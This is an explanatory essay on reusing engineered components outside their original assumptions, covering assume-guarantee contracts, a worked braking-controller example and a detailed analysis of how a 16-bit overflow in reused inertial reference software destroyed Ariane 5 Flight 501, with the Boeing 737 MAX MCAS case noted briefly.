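# Component reuse outside its original assumptions: Ariane 5 Flight 501, the Boeing 737 MAX and AI components

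## When is a component safe to reuse?

Component reuse means carrying code, a design, a safety analysis or an assumption from one engineered system into another. Engineers reuse components to save work and because a part with years of good service seems safer than a new one. But that service record, and any tests or proofs that accompany it, come from a particular setting. If the new setting differs in a way that matters, a component can work exactly as designed and still destroy the system around it.

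The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, with nobody aboard. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 m, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). Its inertial reference system (SRI, after the French name), which measures the rocket's attitude and motion, ran software taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The system shut down when a value grew larger than it ever had on the older rocket.

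In the other case, two Boeing 737 MAX 8s crashed, killing all 346 people aboard. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019 with 157. On both aircraft, a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly trimmed the nose down because of false readings from an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would promptly recognize and correct the problem, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the pilots' responses did not match this assumption.

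### Assumptions, guarantees and contracts

A component is a part of a system that people design and check as a unit. It can be software, hardware or a trained model. Its environment is everything it interacts with, including other components, physical conditions and people. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) uses a car's motor as an example. The parts that interact with the motor make up its environment, and the motor is part of theirs.

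No component behaves correctly in every environment. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the example of a circuit whose input line carries an improper voltage halfway between 0 and 1. Nobody can expect the circuit to produce a sensible output, so its specification has to rule out such inputs. When a team splits a known system into parts, it can leave such conditions implicit because each part's environment is simply the other parts. The designers of a reusable component do not know where it will be used, so Abadi and Lamport argue that they must state its assumptions explicitly.

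An assumption is a condition on the environment that a safety argument relies on but does not establish. A guarantee is what engineers have shown the component to do whenever its assumptions hold. A contract is the assumptions and guarantees written together, usually as a pair (A, G).

The term "contract" comes from commerce, and Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explains it with the example of a Paris courier. The customer pays 100 francs and hands over a package that weighs at most 5 kg and measures no more than 2 metres in any dimension. The courier must then deliver it within four hours. If the package weighs 8 kg, the courier has no obligation to deliver it, though it may still do so on time. Under Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, a customer who meets the listed conditions is entitled to the result, and the courier cannot add conditions afterwards.

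For engineered systems, A and G can be treated as sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is one complete history of what happens between a component and its surroundings. A component meets the contract if each of its behaviours that lies in A also lies in G. An environment is legal if all its behaviours lie in A. *Pacti* (2023), a paper on computing with contracts, treats joining two components as taking the intersection of their behaviours, so only histories possible for both can occur. When a component that meets the contract is used in a legal environment, every history that can occur lies in A and therefore in G.

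Engineers may rely on the old guarantee in a new environment if they can show that the environment satisfies the contract's assumption A. If it does not, the old proof is still valid but gives no information about the new use. If A never holds in the new system, the component technically meets its contract even if the system crashes every time.

Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, warn against treating what a design assumes as something it ensures. A keyboard's designer may assume that a user never presses two keys at once, but the keyboard can't prevent it. The assumption only limits the designer's promise to cases where the user presses one key at a time.

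### A braking controller on a faster vehicle

Suppose a supplier certifies that a braking controller will stop a vehicle within 40 m. The certificate assumes a speed of at most 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², which depends on the tyres and the road.

A vehicle that slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so its stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*). At the highest permitted speed, 20 m/s, and the weakest permitted braking, 5 m/s², it takes 4 seconds to stop at an average of 10 m/s, so it travels 40 m. Lower speeds and harder braking shorten the distance, so the vehicle stops within 40 m in every permitted case.

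Now an engineer moves the controller, unchanged, to a vehicle that travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The vehicle takes 6 seconds to stop, at an average speed of 15 m/s, so it covers 90 m. The speed is only half again as high, but the stopping distance has more than doubled because it grows with the square of speed. At 40 m, the certified stopping distance, the vehicle is still moving at about 22 m/s, which is faster than the certified maximum speed at the start of braking.

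The component has no new bug, and a retest under the original conditions would pass. Ten thousand successful stops from 20 m/s would be good evidence for the guarantee but almost none about what happens at 30 m/s, because all of those stops lie inside A.

| Speed | Deceleration | Assumptions hold? | Stopping distance | Stops within 40 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | Yes | 40 m | Yes |
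| 30 m/s | 5 m/s² | No | 90 m | No |
| 20 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | No | 80 m | No |
| 22 m/s | 8 m/s² | No | about 30 m | Yes |

In the last row, the vehicle exceeds the speed its certificate covers but still stops in time, because the road gives more grip than the supplier assumed. A new use that breaks an assumption may therefore still be safe, but it needs its own safety argument, and someone has to notice that need before they can supply the argument.

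### Joining components

A contract doesn't specify who must ensure that assumption A holds. For software, Meyer's answer is that if a program calls a routine without meeting the routine's conditions, the bug is in the caller. In a system built from many components, engineers have to discharge each assumption, which means showing that it is true using either another component's guarantee or evidence about the world.

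In the vehicle, a speed governor could guarantee the 20 m/s limit. No component controls the weather, so the 5 m/s² has to be supported by evidence, such as friction measurements on the roads in question with worn tyres. The governor will have its own assumptions, such as that the wheel-speed sensor reads correctly, and these must also be shown to hold. Any assumption that remains becomes an assumption of the whole vehicle, and the maker passes it on to the driver as an instruction not to use the vehicle on ice.

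Abadi and Lamport's 1993 paper turns this into what they call the Composition Principle. It has three conditions:

1. The components' guarantees, taken together, yield the guarantee wanted for the system.
2. Each component's assumption follows from the system's own environment assumption plus the guarantees of the components.
3. Each component meets its own contract.

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives a formula for the contract of the combined system. It first rewrites each component's guarantee G as "A fails or G holds", where A is that component's assumption. The system's guarantee is then the intersection of the components' guarantees. Its assumption is the set of behaviours in which either all the components' assumptions hold or at least one guarantee fails. This means the outside world has to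 supply only what the components do not supply to each other. Fitting the governor therefore removes the speed limit from the vehicle's assumptions, but those about the sensor and the road remain.

Abadi and Lamport point out that this reasoning is circular, because it uses the guarantees to establish the assumptions, and the guarantees hold only under those assumptions. Such reasoning is sometimes valid and sometimes not, and their 1995 paper has a simple example of each case. Two processes repeatedly copy each other's output, and both outputs start at 0. If each process guarantees that its output will always be 0, assuming that the other's is, the combined guarantee holds, because the first process to change its output would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held. If each instead guarantees that its output will eventually be 1, assuming that the other's will be, the combined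 guarantee fails. Each process still meets its contract, since it would copy a 1 if one ever arrived, but both outputs stay at 0 forever.

A violation of "always 0" happens at a definite instant, but "eventually 1" can be violated without failing at any instant, because the 1 could still come later. Logicians call a property that can fail only at a definite instant a safety property, which is a narrower sense of "safety" than the everyday one. The main condition in Abadi and Lamport's proof of the Composition Principle is that the environment assumptions are safety properties. The guarantees may include "eventually" promises.

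Organisations can create a simpler, non-mathematical circle of assumptions when the supplier assumes that the customer will check the speed range, the customer assumes that the supplier already has, and nobody checks. Meyer would assign each condition to exactly one party. He argues against having both sides test it because redundant checks add complexity, which leads to bugs. For a brake, a designer might reasonably want the second check anyway, but each condition still needs at least one named owner.

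### Replacing a component

When a component is replaced but its environment stays the same, the replacement is safe for existing users if its assumptions are no stricter than the old component's and its guarantees are at least as strong. Meyer compares this to subcontracting. A subcontractor may accept a wider range of jobs or deliver a better result, but may not refuse work that the main contractor agreed to take or deliver a worse result. This relation is called refinement. In terms of sets, with guarantees rewritten as above, (A′, G′) refines (A, G) when A′ contains A and G′ is contained in G.

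People who compare only the guarantees can accept an invalid replacement. Assuming a deceleration of at least 6.25 m/s², a new controller might be certified to stop within 32 m from 20 m/s, which is 8 m less than the old one. It would not be a valid replacement, because a road that offers only 5 m/s² meets the old controller's assumption but not the new one's. A controller certified to stop within 40 m for every combination of speed and grip in which *v*²/2*a* is at most 40 m would be valid, because it covers everything the old certificate covered and adds cases like the last row of the table.

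In reuse, the component stays the same and the environment changes. Reuse is safe only if the new environment stays within the component's assumptions, A. Real projects often change both the component and the environment. Engineers then have to check the changed component's assumptions against the new environment from scratch, because comparing each with its counterpart in the old system is not enough.

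### How an assumption fails its users

All of this assumes that the people reusing a component know what A is. Often they don't, for three distinct reasons.

The assumption may never have been stated. The braking calculation above assumes, without saying so, that the vehicle starts to slow as soon as the brakes are applied. If the hydraulics need half a second to build up pressure, the vehicle travels another 10 m at 20 m/s and stops in 50 m, even though its speed and deceleration are both within the certificate's limits. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, describe incomplete accounts of the conditions of use as a recurrent cause of failure between manufacturers and suppliers, particularly missing failure modes and boundary conditions. They expect contracts to help by requiring assumptions to be stated. That is plausible, but a contract's author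 can only list the conditions that come to mind, and perhaps nobody knows all the conditions a trained AI model depends on.

An assumption may also be documented where the reviewers did not see it. The 20 m/s limit might be in an appendix to a test report while the summary page gives only the 40 m. On Ariane, the project partners had agreed to leave the conversion that later overflowed unprotected. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that their reasoning was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review" by the volume of documents.

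A recorded assumption can also be true at first and become false after a later change. For example, a vehicle maker might raise the governor setting from 20 to 30 m/s for a new market. The brake file is complete, easy to find and was correct when an engineer signed it, but nobody has a reason to open it because the brakes have not changed. Any change to a system raises this possibility, as when Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds partway through the development of the 737 MAX.

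The remedy depends on whether the assumption is unstated, buried or outdated. Unstated assumptions have to be searched for. In the European Space Agency's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the Board asked for all the flight software to be searched for implicit assumptions, in the code and its justification documents, about the values that the equipment provides. Each assumption was then to be checked against the restrictions on that equipment's use. A buried assumption should be moved into the document that the next user will read. An outdated assumption needs either someone to review it whenever the surroundings change or a check that runs while the system operates. Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, has an option to raise an exception as soon as a call breaks a stated condition, though he intends it mainly for debugging. A similar check in the braking controller would report the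 new governor setting the first time the vehicle went above 20 m/s, but it would miss the half-second delay in the hydraulics because nobody had written that condition down.

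## How did software that worked on Ariane 4 destroy Ariane 5?

In the braking example, a check that ran while the vehicle was moving would have reported the broken assumption. Ariane 5 had something close to this. The processor in each of its two inertial reference systems (SRIs) detected that a number had grown too large for its 16-bit format. The number came from a calculation that had no use after lift-off. Each processor then shut down, as the specification required, and the rocket lost all its attitude data.

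### What the SRI measures

A rocket steers by swivelling its engine nozzles, so it needs constant data on which way it is pointing and how it is moving. The Ariane 5 SRI gets this data from accelerometers and from laser gyros, which sense rotation. The SRI's computer turns the readings into angles and velocities and sends them to the On-Board Computer, which runs the flight program and moves the nozzles of the two solid boosters and the Vulcain main engine.

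Flight 501 carried two SRIs with identical hardware and software. SRI 2 was active, while SRI 1 ran in parallel as a backup so that the On-Board Computer could switch to it immediately if SRI 2 failed.

An SRI tracks attitude by adding up rotations from a starting attitude, which it must establish precisely before launch in a step called alignment. While the rocket stands on the pad, the accelerometers sense only gravity, which gives the vertical. The gyros sense only the Earth's rotation, about 15 degrees an hour, which gives north. Any other signal must be sensor error, and the alignment software uses it to estimate the size of the error.

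That reasoning no longer works once the rocket lifts off, because the alignment software treats the rocket's real movements as sensor errors and produces meaningless results. On Flight 501, those results were harmless for about 29 seconds. De Dalmau and Gigou (1997) report in *Ariane-5*, based on the telemetry, that flight control performed normally until the SRIs failed.

### Why alignment continued in flight

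The software kept aligning because of a problem with countdowns on earlier Ariane rockets. On Ariane 4, the SRI entered flight mode 9 seconds before the end of the countdown. With 5 seconds left, the launcher began operations that took several hours to reset. If controllers stopped the countdown between those two moments, they might still launch that day, but a normal alignment took 45 minutes or more and the launch window might close first. The engineers therefore let alignment continue for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, which gave the ground equipment time to regain full control of the launcher so the countdown could resume without a new alignment. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, this requirement was more than ten years old by 1996, and launch teams had used the feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

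Alignment ran for the full 50 seconds whether or not anyone stopped the countdown, and it continued after lift-off. On Ariane 5, flight mode began 3 seconds before H0, when the main engine ignites, so alignment would continue until 47 seconds after H0. The boosters fired and the rocket left the pad 7.5 seconds after H0, according to ESA's *Flight 501 failure* (1996). Alignment would therefore run for about the first 40 seconds of the flight.

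Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation sequence and did not need the feature. The project kept it for what the Board calls "commonality reasons". The Board presumes that engineers thought it unwise to make unnecessary changes to software that worked well on Ariane 4.

*Ariane notes* (Ladkin, 2005) adds history from a later paper by Colin O'Halloran, a member of the Board. The original Ariane 4 unit used mechanical gyros and ran software written in assembler, a low-level language. When engineers replaced the mechanical gyros with laser ones, they rewrote the software in Ada. The process that later failed made little sense with laser gyros, and the Board's best guess was that it had served the mechanical ones. If so, it was already obsolete on Ariane 4. O'Halloran doubts that engineers on Ariane 5 could have known, at that stage of the programme, that quick realignment would be useless.

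Ariane 5 reused old code as well as an old requirement, since the Board found that the unit rewritten in Ada was already flying on Ariane 4. Ladkin concludes that Ariane 5 reused only the requirement, which is fair for the change from assembler to Ada.

### A number too large for 16 bits

The alignment calculation also produced the horizontal bias, BH, which the SRI computed to indicate how precise the alignment was over time. BH is related to the horizontal velocity that the SRI senses, but it is a different quantity. Accounts of the accident often get this wrong. Gleick (1996), in *A bug and a crash*, calls it a "velocity figure", and palm123 (2020), in *Bogues de logiciel et bogues de management*, calls it an acceleration. ESA's figures support the distinction. At H0 + 37 seconds the rocket's total speed was 857 km/h, or about 238 m/s, so a horizontal velocity in metres per second would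 easily have fitted into 16 bits.

The SRI software held BH as a 64-bit floating-point number and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. A floating-point number stores significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, and with 64 bits it can reach about 10³⁰⁸. A 16-bit signed integer can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. When BH passed the upper limit, the conversion had no valid result, so the processor raised an exception, a signal that interrupts normal execution. The Board calls this exception an Operand Error.

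The Ada code excerpt that palm123 reproduces shows how the programmers could have avoided the overflow. For a companion value, the vertical bias, the program first makes a 32-bit integer and compares it with the 16-bit limits. It stores 32,767 if the number is above that limit, stores −32,768 if the number is below that one, and converts only numbers between the two. For BH, the program multiplies by a scale factor and converts the result to 16 bits without checking it. If the program had treated BH the same way as the vertical bias, the SRI would have stored a wrong value for something that nobody needed in flight and kept running.

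On Ariane 4, the missing comparison made no difference because BH could not reach the limit in the first 40 seconds of flight, and the Board considered the margin adequate. Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start and followed a different path, so its horizontal velocity built up five times faster.

The Board's public report gives no values for BH, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the scaled value of BH *t* seconds after lift-off is 8*t*² on Ariane 4 and 40*t*² on Ariane 5.

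| Seconds after lift-off | Invented BH, Ariane 4 | Invented BH, Ariane 5 | Fits in 16 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800 | 4,000 | Both |
| 20 | 3,200 | 16,000 | Both |
| 28 | 6,272 | 31,360 | Both |
| 29 | 6,728 | 33,640 | Ariane 4 only |
| 40 | 12,800 | 64,000 | Ariane 4 only |

When alignment stops at 40 seconds, the Ariane 4 value is 12,800, which is 39% of the limit. BH could therefore grow by a factor of about 2.6 before reaching the limit. An engineer could reasonably call that a large margin, but on Ariane 5 BH grows by a factor of 5. The Ariane 5 curve crosses the limit when 40*t*² = 32,767, at about 28.6 seconds. The example's coefficients put this close to the real crossing, which came at about 29 seconds. The real BH may not have followed a square law, and the Board's factor of five applies to horizontal velocity, not to BH.

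Even the Ariane 4 curve would cross the limit after 64 seconds if alignment kept running. In the example, the conversion is safe on Ariane 4 because BH grows slowly enough to stay under the limit until alignment stops after 40 seconds. On Ariane 5, alignment still stopped after 40 seconds, but BH grew faster.

De Dalmau and Gigou report that 30 seconds into the flight the rocket was 100 m lower than planned and travelling at Mach 0.53 instead of the predicted 0.56, both within specification. The overflow was therefore not caused by an unusually fast flight, and a flight exactly on plan would very probably have ended the same way.

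### Four variables out of seven

The SRI's engineers had considered this kind of failure. They had analysed every operation in the software that could raise an exception, and found seven variables whose conversion to an integer might cause an Operand Error. But they also had to keep the processor's workload to a maximum of 80%, and every check takes processing time. They protected four of the variables and left three, including BH, unprotected. They reasoned that each of the three had either a physical limit or a large margin of safety.

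Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, argue that this analysis was right for Ariane 4 and stopped being right when the trajectory changed. The Board's findings support only part of that. The conclusion was true on Ariane 4, because BH could not reach the limit there, but the engineers seem to have lacked a complete argument for it. The Board found that, at the time of the decision, nobody had analysed or fully understood which values BH might take if alignment continued after lift-off.

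If the decision to leave BH unprotected had been based on a calculation of its largest value, someone could have repeated that calculation with the Ariane 5 figures and seen the answer change. The decision was based instead on a judgement that the margin was large, so there was no calculation to repeat. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables.

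The Board attributes the failure to "specification and design errors" in the SRI software. Le Lann (1996) disagrees in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*. He argues that the range of BH depends on how the rocket flies, which a programmer cannot be expected to work out, so the system's designers must supply it. He adds that if a chip had done the same 16-bit conversion, the rocket would have failed in the same way and investigators would have blamed the hardware. His argument is persuasive about who should have supplied the range but weaker about the missing check, because the software could have capped BH at the 16-bit limit without anyone knowing how large it might become.

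### The last seconds of the flight

The times below come from the findings of the Board, ESA, and de Dalmau and Gigou. The last row is calculated from the 50-second rule.

| Time from H0 | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | The SRIs enter flight mode and the 50 seconds of continued alignment begin |
| 0 s | The Vulcain main engine ignites |
| 7.5 s | The solid boosters ignite and the rocket lifts off |
| 25.7 s | The rocket reaches a set velocity and guidance begins |
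| 36.7 s | SRI 1, the backup, shuts down |
| About 36.75 s | SRI 2, the active unit, shuts down |
| 37 to 39 s | The booster nozzles swivel to their limit, followed by the main engine's |
| About 39 s | The rocket breaks up and the self-destruct system fires |
| 47 s | Alignment would have ended |

The system specification required the SRI to respond to every exception by signalling the failure to the rest of the rocket, saving a record of it in permanent memory and stopping its processor. The backup SRI did this first. The active one followed about 0.05 seconds later, so the On-Board Computer had no working SRI to switch to.

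SRI 2 was now sending a diagnostic bit pattern instead of attitude data. The On-Board Computer processed the pattern as flight data and commanded full deflection of the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned to an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow, and the aerodynamic forces tore the boosters away from the main stage. About 4 km up and 1 km from the launch pad, the separation triggered the self-destruct system, which worked as designed.

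The On-Board Computer treated diagnostic data as flight data, which determined how the rocket was lost, but the rocket was already doomed. With both SRIs stopped, the computer had no correct attitude data to steer by, and the Board considered the loss inevitable from that moment. Le Lann counts the mix-up as a separate design fault, because the computer should have had one task for flight data and another for error messages, but he accepts that correcting it would not have saved Flight 501.

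The evidence for this sequence is unusually good. The rocket could transmit failure details only from whichever SRI failed first, so investigators had to recover SRI 2's record from the wreckage, most of which lay in mangrove swamp and savanna. Search teams found both SRIs, and investigators read the circumstances of the failure from the units' memories. The Board also examined the code, and simulations that ran the SRI software with the flight's actual trajectory reproduced the failure. The only other anomaly the Board singled out, a 10 Hz variation in hydraulic pressure at the main engine's nozzle from 22 seconds on, had no bearing on the loss.

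The rocket was carrying Cluster, a group of four European satellites meant to study how the Sun and the Earth interact. Le Lann puts the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs, or 370 million US dollars, and the delay to the programme at a year.

### Identical units and a shared fault

Shutting down an SRI at the first exception makes sense for the failures that the designers had in mind. The Board traces this rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. If a memory chip in the active SRI breaks, the unit might keep sending plausible but wrong angles. Stopping it at once removes the bad data, and the backup, whose chip is very unlikely to break in the same few minutes, takes over. If each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight (an invented figure), and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million.

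Both SRIs were measuring the same flight and running the same code, so BH overflowed in both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure because one cause disables several redundant units. The Board wrote that the rule led to "the switch-off of two still healthy critical units of equipment".

Let *p* be the chance that a unit fails independently of the other, and *q* the chance that the flight triggers a fault common to both. The chance of losing both units is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*². On Ariane 4, *q* was practically zero for the BH fault, so the result was close to *p*² and the backup gave all the protection its designers intended. On Ariane 5's trajectory, *q* was close to 1, so the value of *p* hardly mattered and adding more identical SRIs would not have helped.

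The Board described the rocket's equipment as having "considerable redundancy". Le Lann objects that two identical units are the weakest form of redundancy. He says that if failed units go silent, a system needs *f* + 1 units to survive *f* failures, because one good unit is left. If failed units can send wrong values, it needs 2*f* + 1, so that the good units can outvote the bad ones. Surviving one failure therefore takes two units in the first case and three in the second. The designers had implicitly assumed that failed units would go silent, but SRI 2 sent a diagnostic pattern that the On-Board Computer used as data.

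Le Lann concedes that a third identical SRI would not have saved the flight either, since it would have failed with the other two. He says that designers have to prove that redundant units share no design faults, or else use units with different designs. Two different SRI designs would have improved the odds on Ariane 5, but both could still have failed. Both design teams would have worked from a specification that left out the Ariane 5 trajectory, and both might have allowed too small a range for BH.

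A less drastic response to the exception would have been enough. An SRI shutdown in flight is permanent, because it is too difficult to recalculate the attitude after the processor has stopped. The Board suggested that the SRIs could instead have kept sending their best estimates of attitude. On this flight those estimates should have been good, since the exception arose in the alignment software and the gyros and accelerometers were working.

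The SRI's supplier had only followed the specification, which required the shutdown. The Board attributed that requirement to a belief that software should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault. On that view, an exception in flight most likely means broken hardware, so switching to the backup is the right response. The Board favored assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods have shown it to be correct. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists corrections that include turning off alignment after lift-off and no longer stopping the processor when it detects a fault. Either change would probably have saved Flight 501.

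## Why was the Ariane fault missed, and would a written contract have exposed it?

After the accident, simulations reproduced the failure using only the SRI's software and the rocket's trajectory. The project had the software and a predicted trajectory before the launch, and its engineers had simulated the whole flight many times. But no test had run the SRI's software along that trajectory.

### A specification without a trajectory

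According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, the project partners jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory data out of the SRI specification. The Board's public report gives no reason. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, infers that the partners assumed the flight profiles of Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 were not very different. Garlington had written flight-control software since 1984 and worked at Lockheed Martin, but had no part in the Ariane project, so this is an informed guess.

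The SRI's specification omitted Ariane 5's trajectory data, and this affected the tests because engineers test a unit against its specification. They tested the SRI rigorously for environmental factors, under conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5. But nobody tested whether it would behave correctly through Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. The Board considers the missing data the main reason nobody ran this test.

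Such a test was feasible on the ground. Engineers could have mounted the SRI on a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and fed it artificial accelerometer signals calculated from the predicted flight. The signals had to be artificial because no test bench can reproduce a rocket's acceleration, so only a real flight could test the SRI as a sealed box. The Board concluded that the ground test would have exposed the failure, whether the supplier ran it or the customer ran it before accepting the unit.

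The SRI's system specification also omitted the operating restrictions that came from how the unit was built, such as the largest BH it could convert. The Board thought that declaring such restrictions should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and that doing so for the SRI would have helped to reveal the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory. In contract terms, the specification lacked both the SRI's assumption, which was the 16-bit limit, and the evidence needed to check it, which was the trajectory.

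### What the reviewers could see

Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to leave BH and two other variables unprotected. The source code showed which variables were protected, but the Board found no reference in it to the reasons for leaving the others unprotected. Miné (2012) reproduces the line that converts BH in *Introduction*, a set of lecture slides. A reviewer reading that line could not tell whether a programmer had forgotten the check or the partners had decided against it. The line contained no reference to Ariane 4 or to the 40 seconds for which the decision held.

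The volume of documents hid the reasons from outside reviewers, yet the Board praises the "completeness and traceability of documents" in its foreword. These judgements are compatible because an engineer who already knew about the decision could trace it, but an outsider had no reason to look for it.

The Board regards reviews as the most important way to prevent failures, and it names the review process as a contributory factor in this one. The reviewers did not fully analyse the limits of the SRI software or realise that the planned tests would not expose them. They also did not foresee what might happen if alignment ran during flight. The Board notes that reviewers in a programme of this size handle thousands of potential problems, and that software design errors of this kind are hard to spot.

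### Simulations without the real SRIs

The other main opportunity to find the fault was at the Functional Simulation Facility, at the prime contractor's site. Engineers there ran many closed-loop simulations, in which the On-Board Computer's commands steer a simulated rocket and the rocket's simulated motion determines the next sensor readings. They simulated the planned trajectory, trajectories disturbed by the atmosphere or by variations in the rocket, and equipment failures.

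Much of the equipment in these simulations was real, but software modules replaced the two SRIs. The modules imitated the SRIs' output without simulating their inner workings in detail, so they could not reproduce the overflow. Engineers connected a real SRI for some open-loop tests, in which the computer's commands have no effect on the sensor readings. The Board understood that those tests checked only the electrical connections and basic communication over the data bus.

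| Test | Real SRI software? | Ariane 5 trajectory? |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment qualification | Yes | No |
| Open-loop tests | Yes | No |
| Closed-loop simulations | No | Yes |
| Flight 501 | Yes | Yes |
| Simulations after the accident | Yes | Yes |

The original plan was different. When the project defined its approach to testing, it recognised the importance of including the SRIs and considered two ways of doing so. Engineers could put each unit on a three-axis moving table and inject only the accelerometer signals, which would be accurate but expensive. Or they could inject both the accelerometer and the gyro signals, which would be cheaper but only as good as the simulation behind them. Either way, the complete SRI software would run. The project chose to inject both signals, but in 1992 it reversed the decision and left the real SRIs out. The Board lists four reasons:

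1. Engineers should consider the SRIs fully qualified at equipment level.
2. The On-Board Computer's navigation software depends critically on precise SRI measurements, and the facility's electronics could not produce test signals that precise.
3. Engineers can simulate equipment failures only with a model, not with the real equipment.
4. The SRI works in steps of 1 millisecond and the facility's simulation in steps of 6 milliseconds, which would complicate the electronics between them and might reduce the precision further.

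The Board called these arguments technically valid, but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that the SRI's own qualification, or its earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated it. A system simulation is supposed to check both the connections between the parts and the whole system for its particular application. The Board would have accepted a less accurate simulation to include the real units, because analysis and computer simulation can demonstrate the guidance system's precision separately.

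The two arguments about precision are weak for this fault. In the invented example where BH grows as 40*t*², test signals that made BH 10% too small would still have caused an overflow after about 30 seconds, well before alignment stopped. The argument about failures justifies using a model for the runs with failures, but the project could have used real SRIs for the other runs.

The belief that the SRIs were already fully qualified did more to let the fault go unnoticed. At each level of Ariane 5's qualification, engineers were meant to check whatever they could not check at the level before. The Board accepts that a simulator may replace real equipment, but only after a careful check that earlier tests have covered everything. The equipment tests had left out the trajectory, and the engineers planning the system simulations relied on those tests. The Board says that including the real SRIs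 in the simulations "could" have revealed the failure, a slightly weaker claim than the one it makes about the missing equipment test.

### Had anyone worked out how large BH could get?

The Board's commentary says that the reasoning behind BH's supposed margin "turned out to be faulty", while its formal findings say that nobody had analysed or fully understood BH's values after lift-off. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if nobody had analysed the values, it is hard to see where the margin came from.

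The engineers may have been thinking of a rocket on the launch pad. Alignment exists for that situation, and BH should stay small while the rocket stands still, so the margin would be large. Their mistake would then have been to apply that conclusion to the 40 seconds of flight. The wording of the finding fits this reading, since it concerns only the values after lift-off. Alternatively, they may have considered the flight but judged the margin from a general sense of how Ariane 4 flies, without calculating it. The Board's public report does not settle the matter, and its more detailed technical report had a restricted circulation.

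Under either reading, a written contract could not simply have recorded an existing analysis. Anyone could see the 16-bit limit from the data type. But if the finding is right, nobody had worked out what that limit meant for a rocket in flight, and the contract would have had to prompt someone to do so.

### The argument for a precondition

In *Design by Contract* (a slightly different version of *Put it in the contract*), Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) attribute the loss to the reuse of an Ariane 4 module with no precise specification attached to it, and conclude that "reuse without a contract is sheer folly". They do not blame incompetence, management, the programming language, the implementation or the tests.

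Their remedy is a precondition, a condition that must hold whenever a program calls a routine. In Meyer's language, Eiffel, it follows the word "require":

```
convert (horizontal_bias: INTEGER): INTEGER is
   require
      horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

The code that calls the routine must ensure that BH does not exceed the stated maximum. Jézéquel and Meyer ask whether a language and method with such contracts would have prevented the crash, and answer "probably yes". They describe three ways this could have happened. Engineers could have switched the checks on during testing, which might have caught the error. They could also have left the checks on in flight, although Jézéquel and Meyer doubt that the SRI's performance limits would have allowed it. Most importantly, in their view, tools could have extracted the preconditions from the code as documentation. A competent quality-assurance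 team would then have compared every call with its precondition and found that Ariane 5 violated this one.

### Garlington's objections

Garlington first objects that the precondition, as written, would not have caught the error. It takes an integer, but the SRI failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the failure would have come before the check. The precondition also has no lower limit, although a number below −32,768 would overflow just as one above 32,767 would.

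The maximum is also hard to choose, because a program often scales a physical quantity before storing it, and the limit then depends on the scale factor. Garlington illustrates this with an Ada program and invented numbers. BH can range from −25 to 25, which the program scales to the full 16-bit range. The largest Ariane 4 value is 20, which becomes 26,214. If someone took a maximum of 30 from a system specification without checking the scaling, the precondition would accept a BH of 28, and the conversion would overflow.

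The line that Miné reproduces does scale BH. A corrected precondition, with *s* for the amount of BH that one unit of the stored integer represents, would be:

−32,768 ≤ BH / *s* ≤ 32,767

This correction is easy to make, and the original was only an illustration in a two-page article. But the article was written after the accident, with the Board's report available, and its two versions still give different limits. *Design by Contract* has a signed integer and a limit of 2¹⁵ (32,768), which agrees with the Board, while *Put it in the contract* has an unsigned integer and a limit of 2¹⁶ (65,536). In the invented example, BH reaches 64,000 when alignment stops, so a check based on the higher limit would never have reported a problem. An engineer on Ariane 4 would have had to write the precondition without knowing that this variable would later cause the loss of a rocket.

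A correct precondition helps as documentation only if four other conditions are met, and Garlington doubts each of them. The programmers have to include it, although they considered an overflow improbable. The right people have to read it, but the SRI's supplier may have lacked expertise in the rocket as a whole, and the system engineers with that expertise often prefer prose to source code. Those readers then have to give this precondition enough attention among many others. Finally, they need Ariane 5's flight profile, which the partners had deliberately left out of the specification. A reviewer from the prime contractor could have obtained the profile, but the prime contractor had helped decide to omit it.

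Garlington's last objection is the strongest, because the Board's findings support it directly. The others concern what reviewers would probably have done, and a stated limit might have changed that.

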